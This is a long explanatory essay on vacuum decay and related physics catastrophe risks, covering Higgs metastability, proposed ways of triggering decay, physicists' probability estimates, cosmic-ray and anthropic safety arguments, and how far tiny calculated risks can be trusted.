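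This result could change if the top quark turns out to be slightly lighter, which might keep λ positive at every energy. Strumia notes that present uncertainties still allow a completely stable vacuum. The calculation also assumes that the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and of every force except gravity, holds at energies about a million times higher than the Large Hadron Collider can reach. Nobody has tested this assumption, which is why vacuum decay counts as an unknown-physics scenario even though the theory behind it is well established.

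### How a bubble would form

For decay to begin, a bubble of the deeper vacuum has to form and be big enough to keep growing. *Destroying the universe*, a 2026 forum post subtitled "How hard can it be?", compares this to carbon dioxide coming out of a fizzy drink. Making a bubble's surface costs energy, while filling its volume releases energy. For a bubble with a thin wall, the total is

E(R) = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ΔV,

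where R is the radius, σ is the energy in each unit of wall area, and ΔV is the energy that each unit of volume releases. In a small bubble the surface cost wins, and the bubble collapses. Beyond the critical radius, 2σ/ΔV, further growth releases more energy than it costs. The bubble then keeps growing, and its wall soon approaches the speed of light.

A bubble can also appear without outside energy, by quantum tunnelling through the barrier. Coleman (1977) developed the theory of this process in *Fate of the false vacuum*. Because energy is conserved, the bubble must appear at a radius of 3σ/ΔV, where the energy needed to form its wall (σ per unit area) equals the energy released inside it. The probability of this is roughly proportional to e^(−S), where S = 27π²σ⁴/(2ΔV³). Raising σ by 20% roughly doubles S, which squares an already tiny probability.

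The second Higgs valley may be far deeper than ours. A real bubble would then have a thick wall, and a different formula would apply, S ≈ 8π²/(3|λ|). Since |λ| is about a hundredth, S is roughly one or two thousand. Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz calculated in 2018 that the vacuum should last about 10¹³⁹ years, with 95% confidence that it will last more than 10⁵⁸ years. The range is wide because an exponential in the calculation magnifies small errors in the measured masses. For comparison, the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. 4gravitons' *In Scientific American, With a Piece on Vacuum Decay* (2025) mentions a later adjustment to the calculation that made decay slightly more likely, but still extremely improbable.

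Spontaneous Higgs decay therefore poses little risk to a civilisation, even over trillions of years. The danger would come from somebody making a bubble, on purpose or by accident.

### Collisions and fireballs

Strumia calculates that the lowest-energy bubble able to grow contains only about 500 joules, roughly the energy needed to lift a 50-kilogram person by a metre. The difficulty is concentrating that energy in a region about three billion times narrower than a proton. It would also have to take the form of a thousand or more Higgs bosons in step with one another, so that they make up one smooth bulge in the Higgs field.

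The most obvious way to trigger vacuum decay is to smash two particles together. A powerful enough accelerator could supply the energy, but nearly all of it would go into ordinary debris. The chance that two particles turn into a thousand coordinated Higgs bosons is around e^(−1000), or one in 10⁴³⁴, comparable to the chance of spontaneous decay. More energy hardly helps. In the simplified case of a thin wall, it reduces the exponent to about 16% of its original size at best, and Strumia's rougher arguments for the actual Higgs field suggest almost no reduction.

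Strumia cites a calculation in which the rate of producing N Higgs bosons stays exponentially small. This addresses a possible loophole that physicists named "Higgsplosion". In the standard approximation, the rate grows with N!, the product of all the whole numbers up to N, and would become huge at about the number needed for a bubble. But the approximation breaks down at the same point, and the later calculation does not depend on it.

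The heat of a fireball made by colliding many particles at once might carry the Higgs field over the energy barrier, but the hot plasma also raises that barrier. Its particles gain mass from the Higgs field, so increasing the field takes more energy when many of them are present. For the same value of λ, the exponent suppressing the transition in a hot plasma is about a quarter of the one for spontaneous decay, but still in the hundreds. According to Strumia, the suppression persists at every temperature.

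Very dense matter fails to trigger vacuum decay for a similar reason. *Destroying the universe* notes that raising the Higgs field inside a lump of matter would make the lump heavier, which takes energy. Even the core of a neutron star is not nearly dense enough to shift the field by the required amount.

### Building the bubble deliberately

The remaining option is to assemble the thousand Higgs bosons directly. In Strumia's simulations, a spherical wave of them converges on a point. If the wave is slightly too weak, the field at the centre rises far above the hilltop and then sinks back. A slightly stronger wave makes a bubble that grows without limit. The laws of physics therefore allow such a wave to trigger decay if the Higgs potential has a second valley. The question is whether anyone could make the wave.

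Strumia suggests a ring of colliders that would use muons, heavier relatives of electrons, to produce Higgs bosons aimed at the same spot. According to *Destroying the universe*, a beam of the required energy would need an accelerator 25 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Even at that energy, a Higgs boson would travel less than half a micrometre before decaying, so the colliders would have to produce it almost at the target. Even with beams as dense as quantum mechanics allows, fewer than one muon encounter in a hundred million would produce a Higgs boson. Producing a thousand at once would take over a hundred billion encounters, and the debris from the failed ones would probably destroy the wave.

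The post's author has a deeper objection, which is that normal collisions make the wrong kind of Higgs boson. A normal collision makes a Higgs boson in one place, travelling in one direction, but the converging wave needs each one spread over a whole spherical shell, with every part moving inwards. To make such a boson, somebody would first have to spread a muon and its antiparticle over the same shell, in matching quantum states. The author calls preparing even one such pair "completely fantastical", and the bubble needs about a thousand of them.

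Strumia has since found another approach, reopening a question that had seemed close to settled. The abstract of the paper's first version, released in 2023, proposed only the incoming Higgs wave. A 2026 update, prepared with help from Claude and ChatGPT, adds a scheme using electron beams. At least four beams, all with the same direction of spin relative to their motion, would meet at one point and create an intense field related to electricity. That field would pull pairs of Higgs particles and antiparticles out of the vacuum. The antiparticles would escape, while the particles would stay trapped in the centre and stimulate the production of more, much as light builds up in a laser. The trap would both produce the Higgs bosons and put them in step, so nobody would have to make them one by one.

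Strumia simulated this for beams of different strengths. At a strength of 90, in the paper's units, the trapped Higgs particles built up and then levelled off. At 100, they produced a bubble that expanded at the speed of light. The run at 100 used about 20 million electrons with a total energy of about 160 million joules, roughly the energy in five litres of petrol. But each electron would need about 5 × 10¹⁰ GeV. An accelerator with the same energy gain per metre as the post's muon machine would have to be more than three times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

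The result is preliminary, and Strumia says that a full computation is needed. Strumia chose favourable conditions and left out collisions between particles, heating and other fields that might build up instead of the Higgs. Any of these could change the outcome, because the calculation is rough and the threshold lies between 90 and 100. Still, the electron scheme avoids the main objections to the muon colliders, and *Destroying the universe* does not discuss it.

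### Tiny black holes

A very small black hole might help vacuum decay start, much as a scratch or a speck of dirt helps bubbles form in a fizzy drink by supplying part of their surface. Gregory (2023), in *Primordial Black Holes and Higgs Vacuum Decay*, reviews calculations in which black holes dramatically increase the decay rate. The best-known of these calculations appears in a 2015 paper that Gregory wrote with Burda and Moss.

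Shkerin and Sibiryakov (2021), Strumia (2022), and Geller and Telem (2026) disagree, and conclude that decay remains exponentially suppressed. Black holes give off more heat as they shrink, so one small enough to matter would be extremely hot. Strumia thinks its effect would be much like a fireball's, with a decay rate that stays exponentially slow. The two sides disagree about how to do a calculation, so theorists should be able to settle the question without an experiment. *Destroying the universe* gives an 80% probability that the sceptics are right, but acknowledges that its author isn't expert enough to judge the arguments in detail.

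Even if Gregory is right, somebody would still have to make the black hole. The simplest way is to collide two particles at about 10¹⁹ GeV, the Planck energy, where gravity becomes as important as the other forces. With existing methods, the accelerator would be more than ten thousand light years long. The strongest electric fields that empty space can sustain would shorten it to around ten million kilometres, but nobody knows how to build a machine that uses them. The particles would also be such small targets that, at near-future beam densities, two would collide only once in many times the age of the universe. Nobody is sure that collisions at exactly this energy would make black holes, because that depends on the unknown theory of quantum gravity.

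### Why anyone would try

A civilisation might set off vacuum decay during an experiment that some of its members considered safe. Others might threaten to do it to gain power, or do it to end suffering on an astronomical scale. Stone, Wright and Saleh's forum article *Vacuum Decay* lists all these possibilities. Strumia adds the more ordinary motive of obtaining energy. A bubble releases far more energy than it takes to make, and Strumia asks whether firing particles at it from all sides could contain it. Most particles would become very heavy on entering the bubble, so they would push its wall inwards.

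The margin for error would be tiny. In Strumia's example, the bubble's own gravity becomes important once the bubble is about 10⁻¹⁶ metres across, a fraction of the width of a proton. It grows to that size in less than a billionth of a billionth of a second. Strumia says nobody has established that such control is possible. The idea still matters for assessing the risk, because a power source would attract many more people than a doomsday weapon.

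### What physicists believe

For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked physicists for their own probability estimates. They identified 105 researchers with suitable expertise and received 20 replies, 85% of them from researchers who had published on vacuum decay.

The first question was how likely it is that our vacuum is metastable. The average answer was 45.6%, but the replies fell into three groups. Seven people answered between 0 and 10%, six said 50%, and seven said between 70 and 95%. Several of the six who said 50% meant that nobody could know, rather than that the chances were even.

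The groups disagreed less about physics than these numbers suggest. Fourteen respondents accepted that the Standard Model predicts a metastable vacuum, and thirteen of them also thought that the model was wrong, likely to change or unreliable at such high energies. Of those thirteen, six concluded that the prediction was probably false, four concluded that no prediction was possible, and three thought that people should use the best theory they have and gave answers of about 70% or more. Most of the spread therefore reflects different attitudes to using a theory outside its tested range, so more expertise of the same kind won't necessarily reduce it.

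The second question was how likely it is that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably induce decay, assuming that the vacuum is metastable. Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8%, which cannot be right if their description of the answers is correct. They say that eleven people answered 0%, five answered between 90 and 100%, one answered 50% and one answered 10%. The average across all twenty respondents would then be at least 25.5%, even if the two whom the description leaves out both answered 0%.

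The reported standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are, points to the same conclusion. It is 42, but twenty answers between 0 and 100 with an average of 18.8 can't have a standard deviation above about 40. If the two missing answers were zeros and the five high ones averaged 95%, the standard deviation would be 42 and the average about 27%, so the mistake is probably in the average. *Vacuum Decay* offers the raw data on request but repeats the 18.8%, and neither the article nor the comments under it correct the figure. *Vacuum Decay* also reports an average of 36.3% among respondents who had published on the subject and rated their own answers highly, a figure that may need checking too.

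Of the eleven who answered 0%, four argued that if decay could be triggered, it would already have happened, either in the hot early universe or in some violent natural event since. Even if survival proves this much, the argument works best against methods that also occur in nature, and no obvious natural process would arrange a thousand Higgs bosons in step. Three others said that the energy scale is too high or that quantum field theory does not allow decay to be triggered. Two said that experiments act only locally, which is a weak reason because a bubble only has to start locally.

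The five who gave high answers reasoned that a determined civilisation with unlimited technology could do anything the laws of physics allow. They suggested artificial black holes or accelerators as wide as the Sun. But a state can be physically possible even if there is no practical way to reach it. For example, the laws of physics allow a spherical wave of a thousand Higgs bosons, but muons and electrons may be unsuitable for making one. Those who gave high answers and those who gave low ones both relied on general principles, and specific calculations like Strumia's are better evidence.

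### What the average means

An outsider who trusts all twenty physicists equally could reasonably adopt their average answer of 27% as a personal probability. The figure would then mean something like the chance that a randomly chosen respondent's view is right. But none of the answers that Stone and colleagues describe is close to 27%, and further research is unlikely to settle there. The probability will rise to nearly 100% if theorists find a workable method and fall to nearly zero if they show that every method fails.

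The average also depends heavily on who answered. If one person changed their answer from 0 to 100%, the average would rise by five percentage points, and 85 of the physicists Stone and colleagues identified did not reply. Some declined because they feared headlines about dangerous accelerators, and Stone and colleagues suspect that the same fear led some respondents to give low answers. Researchers in China could not open the online form. The median, or middle answer, is 0%, so the choice of average changes the conclusion.

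Estimating the chance that somebody could destroy everything within reach requires the raw data, because each person's two answers must be multiplied before the results are averaged. Multiplying 45.6% by 27% gives 12%, but this is correct only if people's answers to the two questions are unrelated.

Even so, 12% is a better rough figure than the 50% in Stone's earlier table. That 50% is close to the survey's average for metastability alone, but a metastable vacuum threatens a galactic civilisation only if someone can disturb it. Using 12% would lower the table's total for the six physics dangers from 71% to 49%.

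### An estimate of 25%

*Destroying the universe* breaks the question into parts and assigns a guessed probability to each. Together, these guesses give a 25% chance that an advanced civilisation could deliberately trigger vacuum decay.

| Claim | Author's credence | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The true particle masses imply a metastable Higgs field | 90% | Better measurements of the top quark |
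| The Standard Model's prediction survives at the energies that matter | 80% | Nothing soon, unless somebody discovers new physics |
| A civilisation could build the coherent Higgs state | 10% | Detailed calculation |
| Small black holes trigger Higgs decay | 20% | Theoretical work |
| A civilisation could make those black holes | 30% | Partly calculation, partly a theory of quantum gravity |
| Quantum gravity makes our vacuum metastable in some other way | 80% | Nothing in sight |
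| A civilisation could trigger that other kind of decay | 20% | Nothing in sight |

The first two rows give about a 70% chance that the Higgs field is metastable. The black-hole route has a 6% chance of working (20% times 30%) and the coherent state has a 10% chance, which combine to about 15%. Multiplying by 70% gives roughly 10% for decay through the Higgs field. The last two rows give 16% for the other channel. If the two channels are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 25%.

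The two channels are not fully independent, since a civilisation that could collide particles at the Planck energy would have a better chance with both. This overlap makes little difference to the total compared with the individual guesses. The total would be 16% if the channels overlapped completely and about 27% if they never overlapped.

The figure for particle masses is the easiest to improve. Depending on the assumptions, current data disfavour a stable vacuum by as little as 0.7 standard deviations, which is weak evidence. An upgraded Large Hadron Collider should start to measure the top quark more precisely in the early 2030s, and a future electron collider could do better still. If these measurements showed that the Standard Model's vacuum is stable, most of the estimated risk from the Higgs channel would disappear.

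The 80% for extrapolating the Standard Model is much harder to check. The author argues that experiments have found few signs of new physics between present energies and the Planck scale, and that theories with new particles in that range tend to look contrived. Many physicists once used similar reasoning to predict new particles near the mass of the Higgs boson, but the Large Hadron Collider has not found them. The author acknowledges that such arguments are controversial, but attributes the failed prediction to special features of the Higgs mass. The seven physicists in the survey who answered 10% or less would presumably reject the 80% figure.

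Theorists could work on the coherent state now because the relevant physics is already known, and the electron beams are the obvious place to start. If a full calculation showed that the beams fail, the author's 10% might reasonably drop to 1%, and the total would fall to 20%. If the calculation left the method looking as likely as not to work, the total would rise to 47%.

The quantum-gravity channel contributes the most but has the least support. Its 80% figure rests partly on string theory, the best-known attempt to unite gravity with quantum physics, which seems to allow an enormous number of vacua, nearly all of them metastable. The author also points out that the unexplained energy of empty space is very small, as one might expect if many vacua exist and observers can live only in the rare hospitable ones. These are serious arguments, but physicists cannot currently test them.

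The 20% estimate for triggering such a decay has even less support. The author offers it only "if forced to guess", knows of no detailed study, and suspects that, as with the Higgs field, colliding a few particles would not be enough. Cutting this guess to 2% would lower the total from 25% to 12%, and no planned experiment could show which figure is closer to the truth.

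## Does the survival of the Earth and the stars show that such events are rare?

Four of the physicists who gave artificial vacuum decay no chance reasoned that nature would already have set it off. Physicists have used this argument since the 1980s to show that particle accelerators are safe, and they also apply it to strangelets. Its weakness is that nobody could have been around to observe the opposite result.

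### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays are atomic nuclei, mostly single protons, that travel through space at almost the speed of light. Occasionally two of them collide, sometimes with far more energy than any collision in an accelerator. In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated how many such collisions had happened in our past light cone, the part of space and time from which light could have reached us by now. A vacuum bubble that started almost anywhere in that region would already have destroyed us. They estimated about 100,000 collisions at 10¹¹ GeV or more, roughly seven million times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider. As Hut recalls in *Vacuum Stability*, they concluded that there was no need to worry.

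Public concern about a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which would smash gold nuclei together, led to a fuller treatment in the safety review that Wilczek helped write. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues begin by pointing out that energy must be packed into a tiny volume to trigger anything exotic, so total energy is the wrong thing to worry about. A batter hitting a baseball involves far more energy than two colliding gold nuclei.

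They then compare the roughly 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at comparable energies in our past light cone with the roughly 2 × 10¹¹ collisions the collider would produce in ten years. If 10⁴⁷ collisions caused no disaster, the chance per collision is probably not much above one in 10⁴⁷, so the chance for the whole ten years is at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Gold is about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays. If both nuclei have to be gold, the natural collisions are ten billion times rarer, and the limit weakens to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

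The distinction between iron and gold matters because the argument depends on the same collisions having already happened in nature. *Spacetime and vacuum as seen from Moscow*, a physicist's memoir, recalls an early exchange on this point. When its author argued that collisions in the early universe showed accelerators were safe, the reply was "Nobody had collided two nuclei of lead". Hut published an estimate for uranium nuclei in 1984.

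Later work has mostly strengthened the argument as it applies to collisions between two particles. *Destroying the universe* notes that the most energetic cosmic ray ever detected would hit a stationary proton with about 50 times the useful energy of a Large Hadron Collider collision, and that many such rays have struck the Earth. Strumia thinks the usual counts are far too low because they include collisions in open space but not those in the places where cosmic rays gain their energy. Including those could raise the total by tens of orders of magnitude. The *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) repeats the argument about vacuum bubbles and extends it to magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole that might make protons decay.

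The Moon provides a test for strangelets because it has no atmosphere to stop cosmic rays. Jaffe and colleagues calculate that fast iron nuclei hit iron nuclei on its surface about 60 billion times a second. That makes some 10²⁸ collisions in five billion years, none of which has turned the Moon into strange matter.

But collisions on the Moon differ from those in a collider. In a collider, two nuclei that meet head-on at equal speeds could leave a strangelet almost at rest. On the Moon, a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, so a strangelet would fly off at high speed and might break up before it stopped. Jaffe and colleagues accept that the lunar evidence becomes useless if strangelets form only in gold collisions, only at Brookhaven's energies or above, and only at rest relative to the collision. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, examines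 such loopholes. They remove evidence for safety without making a dangerous strangelet more likely.

### Why survivors always find a clean record

Suppose a universe has 1,600 regions, each with a 50% chance of being destroyed every billion years. After four billion years, about 100 are left. In a second universe, nothing destroys regions, so all 1,600 are left. Astronomers in any surviving region of either universe will find that their region has gone four billion years without a disaster. They can't tell from this record alone which universe they live in, because everyone who is able to check finds the same record.

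This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can exist only where no catastrophe has prevented it. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark described an extreme case in *Nature* in 2005. They argued that if intelligent life takes at least 4.6 billion years to appear, we can't use our survival to rule out, even at 99% confidence, that something typically sterilises a neighbourhood like ours every thousand years. The chance that a given region would last long enough is about one in 10 to the power of two million. In a big enough universe, a few regions would still survive that long, and their inhabitants would see what we see.

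Most people will feel that this reasoning is wrong, since needing such extraordinary luck ought to count against a theory. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the question by looking for evidence that even survivors in a dangerous universe would be unlikely to find.

### The date of the Earth's formation

One argument that such disasters are rare is based on when the Earth formed. If disasters were frequent, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster had much time to strike. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

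To turn this into a number, suppose that catastrophes strike a region at random, once every τ years on average. The chance that the region lasts until time t is then e^(−t/τ). For observers to appear on a planet that forms at time t, the region must also last for the further time s that evolution takes. The chance of that is

e^(−(t+s)/τ) = e^(−t/τ) × e^(−s/τ).

The second factor is the same for early and late planets, so it cancels when one compares them. This is convenient because nobody knows how long evolution usually takes. The birth dates that observers find for their own planets therefore follow

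f*(t) ∝ f(t) e^(−t/τ),

where f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets form. Tegmark and Bostrom took this curve from simulations, which allow for the slow build-up of heavy elements and for planets that supernovae and gamma-ray bursts make uninhabitable.

A short τ shifts f* towards earlier dates. If τ were a billion years, a planet born four billion years before the Earth would have been e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to last long enough to produce observers. Tegmark and Bostrom calculated, for each τ, the share of observers whose planet would have formed at least as late as ours. This share falls below 5% when τ is under 2.5 billion years, and below 0.1% when τ is under 1.1 billion. They therefore concluded that τ is above 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence and above 1.1 billion at 99.9%.

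The last step draws on the Brookhaven review to estimate that nature would trigger these disasters at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator would. If nature does so less than about once in a billion years, the risk from accelerators is below 10⁻⁹ ÷ 1,000, or 10⁻¹² a year.

A column on BioEd Online called the method suspiciously similar to the doomsday argument, and to older attempts to derive probabilities from ignorance by treating unknown possibilities as equally likely. The second comparison isn't quite right, because Tegmark and Bostrom never assumed that all values of τ were equally likely. But they did assume that we are a random pick from all surviving observers, which some philosophers reject.

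### Kent's objection

Eight days after the article appeared, Kent (2005) argued in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that it contained a fundamental error. He wrote that frequent planet-destroying catastrophes do not imply that almost all civilisations would have arisen much earlier than ours. He withdrew the comment two days later, but the objection is right for some of the disasters that Tegmark and Bostrom had in mind.

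If strangelets or small black holes destroy planets one at a time, the danger to each planet begins only when it forms. Its chance of producing observers is then e^(−s/τ) regardless of when it formed, so the factor e^(−t/τ) disappears and f* keeps the shape of f, even if disasters happen every thousand years. But vacuum decay destroys a whole region, including the gas from which later planets would have formed, so that danger begins with the universe.

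In *Nature*, Tegmark and Bostrom claim that the bound applies to any natural catastrophe that permanently sterilises a planet. They qualify this in the supplement, where they say that the bound covers strangelets and black holes if a destroyed planet releases particles that go on to destroy its neighbours. Otherwise they rely on the fact that no other planet in the solar system has turned into a black hole or strange matter. In the revised version they posted online, they thank Kent and use other evidence for the planetary cases.

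The same bias can affect evidence from the survival of neighbouring planets. If Sandberg is right that converting Mars could make the whole solar system uninhabitable, we were bound to find Mars intact, just as we were bound to find the Earth intact.

Distant stars are better evidence, because we could observe the destruction of one and survive. Jaffe and colleagues describe an argument that cosmic rays colliding in interstellar space would make strangelets, which new stars would sweep up as they formed. Each conversion of a star would look something like a supernova, and astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. This evidence is also incomplete, because a strangelet that lasted for more than about a ten-millionth of a second but then decayed would never reach a star, though it might survive long enough to do damage in a collider.

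Kent also doubted the factor of 1,000. If it were only 10, the limit for accelerators would rise from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. This doubt is reasonable for strangelets, since the factor depends on how closely natural collisions match artificial ones. For vacuum decay, 1,000 is far too low. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that gold nuclei have collided in our past light cone about 10¹⁶ times as often per year as they would at Brookhaven. Combining that ratio with Tegmark and Bostrom's billion-year limit gives a chance of vacuum decay of at most about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ over the collider's ten years. The original figure, which ignored the selection effect, was 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Correcting for the selection effect therefore raises the limit by a factor of about 15, which still leaves Brookhaven safe.

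The constant rate is a simplification. The region from which a bubble could reach a given planet grows as the universe ages, so the danger to that planet should rise with time. That would leave even fewer late-forming planets, which would change the exact limit without undermining the argument.

### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) extended the worry to disasters that kill observers only some of the time. In its example, a giant volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in each million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 would have no eruption, and humans would survive one on another 50. Only 50 of the 550 planets with survivors, or 9%, would have a record of an eruption, so the true chance is 5.5 times the frequency in the survivors' records. In general, if P is the chance of the event and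 Q the chance of surviving it, this factor is (1 − P + PQ)/Q.

As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. Their main example is vacuum decay, and they criticise Hut and Rees, as well as the Large Hadron Collider review, for relying on survival as evidence. They are less worried where astronomers have evidence from outside the Earth. Craters can't show whether a 100-kilometre asteroid is likely to hit us, because an earlier impact of that size would have left nobody to find the crater, but astronomers can look for such asteroids with telescopes.

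Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this reasoning leaves out the evidence that survival provides. Survivors on a dangerous planet tend to have seen few eruptions, but such a planet is also unlikely to have survivors for long, so a long history is evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel.

The arithmetic is simple enough to check. Suppose that in 110 periods there were ten eruptions and life survived them all. If the chance of an eruption is P, the probability of this history is proportional to

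P¹⁰ (1 − P)¹⁰⁰ Q¹⁰.

The deadliness of eruptions appears only in Q¹⁰, which is the same whatever P is, so it can't favour one value of P over another. The history is over 10¹⁸ times more probable if P is 1/11, the observed frequency, than if it is 1/2. The general formula in *Anthropic Shadow* has the same structure, and its survival term doesn't affect the estimate of how often disasters happen either. The factor of 5.5 is correct for predicting what survivors will see if P is known to be 1/2, but it isn't a way to estimate P from what they see.

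The remaining objection is that survivors could not have observed anything else. Thomas imagines Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, where there are no eruptions. Jill would have lived to see the Earth destroyed, so everyone should agree that its survival is evidence for her that such eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same facts about the Earth's history. He also knows that he is Jack and not Jill, but this seems to have no bearing on volcanoes, so it would be odd if the two had to draw different conclusions from the same geological record.

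Vacuum decay is harder to assess because it would kill Jill too. Without an outsider, the answer depends on how people should reason about their own existence, and *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) contrasts the two most common approaches. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. In both imaginary universes above, every such observer finds a clean record, so the record doesn't favour either universe. Under the self-indication assumption, you also count the possibility that you might not have existed. The safe universe has 16 times as many surviving regions, so your existence favours it by 16 to 1.

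Thomas gets the same 16 to 1 without the second assumption. He says that before looking at the record, people should give the Earth's survival the chance it has under each theory, just as they would for a series of coin tosses. That chance is 1/16 in the dangerous universe and 1 in the safe one. He admits that this step will be controversial, because a person who starts out not knowing which observer they are may get a different answer. Still, keeping the ordinary rule about chances seems better than giving it up for such a strange starting point.

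The choice matters less for vacuum decay than the long debate suggests, because the two limits differ by less than a factor of two. Thomas applies his method to Tegmark and Bostrom's problem, counting the full 13.7 billion years of survival as evidence, and finds that τ is at least 4.5 billion years at the 95% level. People who reject his view of survival can still use the date of the Earth's formation, which gives Tegmark and Bostrom's limit of 2.5 billion years.

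Both limits are reassuring for the next century but rather weak for a civilisation that hopes to last for billions of years. If τ were 1.1 billion years, the chance of a catastrophe in the next billion would be 60%. Physicists calculate a far longer lifetime for the vacuum, but they derive it from the Standard Model rather than from our survival.

### What nature has never tried

All of this evidence concerns events that happen naturally. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bound does not cover disasters that become possible only with technology, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases. Hostile probes from another civilisation are a mixed case. They could reach us without any human action, but only after somebody had built them, so billions of years without an attack before the first builders appeared would be little evidence about the danger now.

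Natural events have not tested the more promising ways of triggering vacuum decay either. *Destroying the universe* points out that three cosmic rays very rarely meet at one point at the highest energies, and that large numbers of them have never done so. Engineered collisions between many particles are therefore "totally unconstrained" by cosmic rays. Collisions between two particles at the Planck energy are also unconstrained.

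The heat of the early universe provides a different test, but direct evidence reaches only to temperatures equivalent to a few thousandths of a GeV. Most physicists think the universe was once far hotter, though they can't yet confirm it. Small black holes left over from that time could have helped test whether black holes trigger decay, but astronomers haven't confirmed any, and there may never have been any.

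We can learn little from cosmic rays about what engineers could do to the Higgs field. In theory, a collision between two particles is so unlikely to make a bubble that even 10¹⁰⁰ natural collisions would almost certainly not have made one. We would therefore see the same undamaged universe whether or not Strumia's electron beams could destroy it.

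## How far can a tiny calculated probability be trusted?

The Brookhaven reviewers put the chance that their collider would trigger vacuum decay below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. The theory gives a chance of around one in 10⁴³⁴ that a collision between any two particles would trigger it. People make mistakes far more often than that, and one serious mistake could make either number meaningless. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out how much the possibility of such a mistake matters.

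### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a team of experts puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, and A that the experts' argument is sound. Their figure is P(X|A), the probability of X given A, because they worked it out on the assumption that they had made no serious mistake. Anyone deciding what to do needs P(X), which also covers the case where they had:

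P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Together these add a one in a million chance of catastrophe to the experts' one in a billion, making the total about a thousand times their figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

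This correction hardly matters for moderate risks, since a 10% chance and a 10.0001% chance are practically the same. For tiny risks it nearly always raises the probability, because almost any value of P(X|not A) is larger than one in a billion.

One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a study of a large database of biomedical papers, in which journals had retracted about six papers in 100,000. The study estimated that the rate would be between one and ten in 1,000 if all journals' papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, though physicists may make fewer of them than medical researchers do.

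Tiny probabilities can be trustworthy. Ord and colleagues note that nobody could run a lottery if people couldn't judge chances below one in a million. But a lottery is a simple device that people have watched work many times, and there is no such record for the end of the world.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The background theory may be inadequate, the model that applies it to the case may leave something out, or somebody may get the sums wrong. If T, M and C mean that the theory, model and calculation are good enough, then

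P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because his theory was incomplete. He calculated from the planet's rate of heat loss that it was between 20 and 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age. He had left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered, so checking his work more carefully would not have revealed the error.

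The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 shows that a model can fail even when the theory behind it is sound. The designers at Los Alamos, excellent physicists who knew that the stakes were high, expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got fifteen. They had ignored the contribution of lithium-7, an ingredient that turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

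Ord and colleagues estimate how often scientists make calculation errors by looking at hospitals, where a mistake in simple arithmetic can kill a patient. Around 1 to 2% of the doses hospital staff give are wrong. Scientists writing a risk assessment have more time and are probably better at arithmetic, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude better, and suggest a rate of one error per thousand simple calculations.

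The greatest weakness of the vacuum's calculated lifetime is that the theory behind it may be wrong. The calculation assumes that the Standard Model holds at untested energies, and checking the algebra cannot show that it does.

### The thirty steps of the supernova argument

The strangelet risk at Brookhaven is a good test case because physicists have put a number on it. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, used the rate of supernovae to set an upper limit on the risk, since a new star that swept up a slow strangelet made in space would explode.

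Let p be the chance that one collision makes a dangerous strangelet. Dar and colleagues calculated that a star like the Sun would contain about 10¹⁶p of them, and that a typical galaxy would therefore lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶p stars a year. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, and would have noticed if strangelets had raised that rate by half. So p must be below 10⁻¹⁹. Brookhaven planned 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, which gives a risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

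Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument has a 0.3% chance of failing, which is over a million times the bound it is meant to support.

That comparison overstates the problem. The 0.3% must still be multiplied by P(X|not A), and the product exceeds the bound only if P(X|not A) is above about 7 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Many errors would also weaken the bound without eliminating it. For example, Dar and colleagues assume that a strangelet survives collisions at less than a tenth of the speed of light. If the true limit were half that, the bound would be eight times weaker, at 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ a year.

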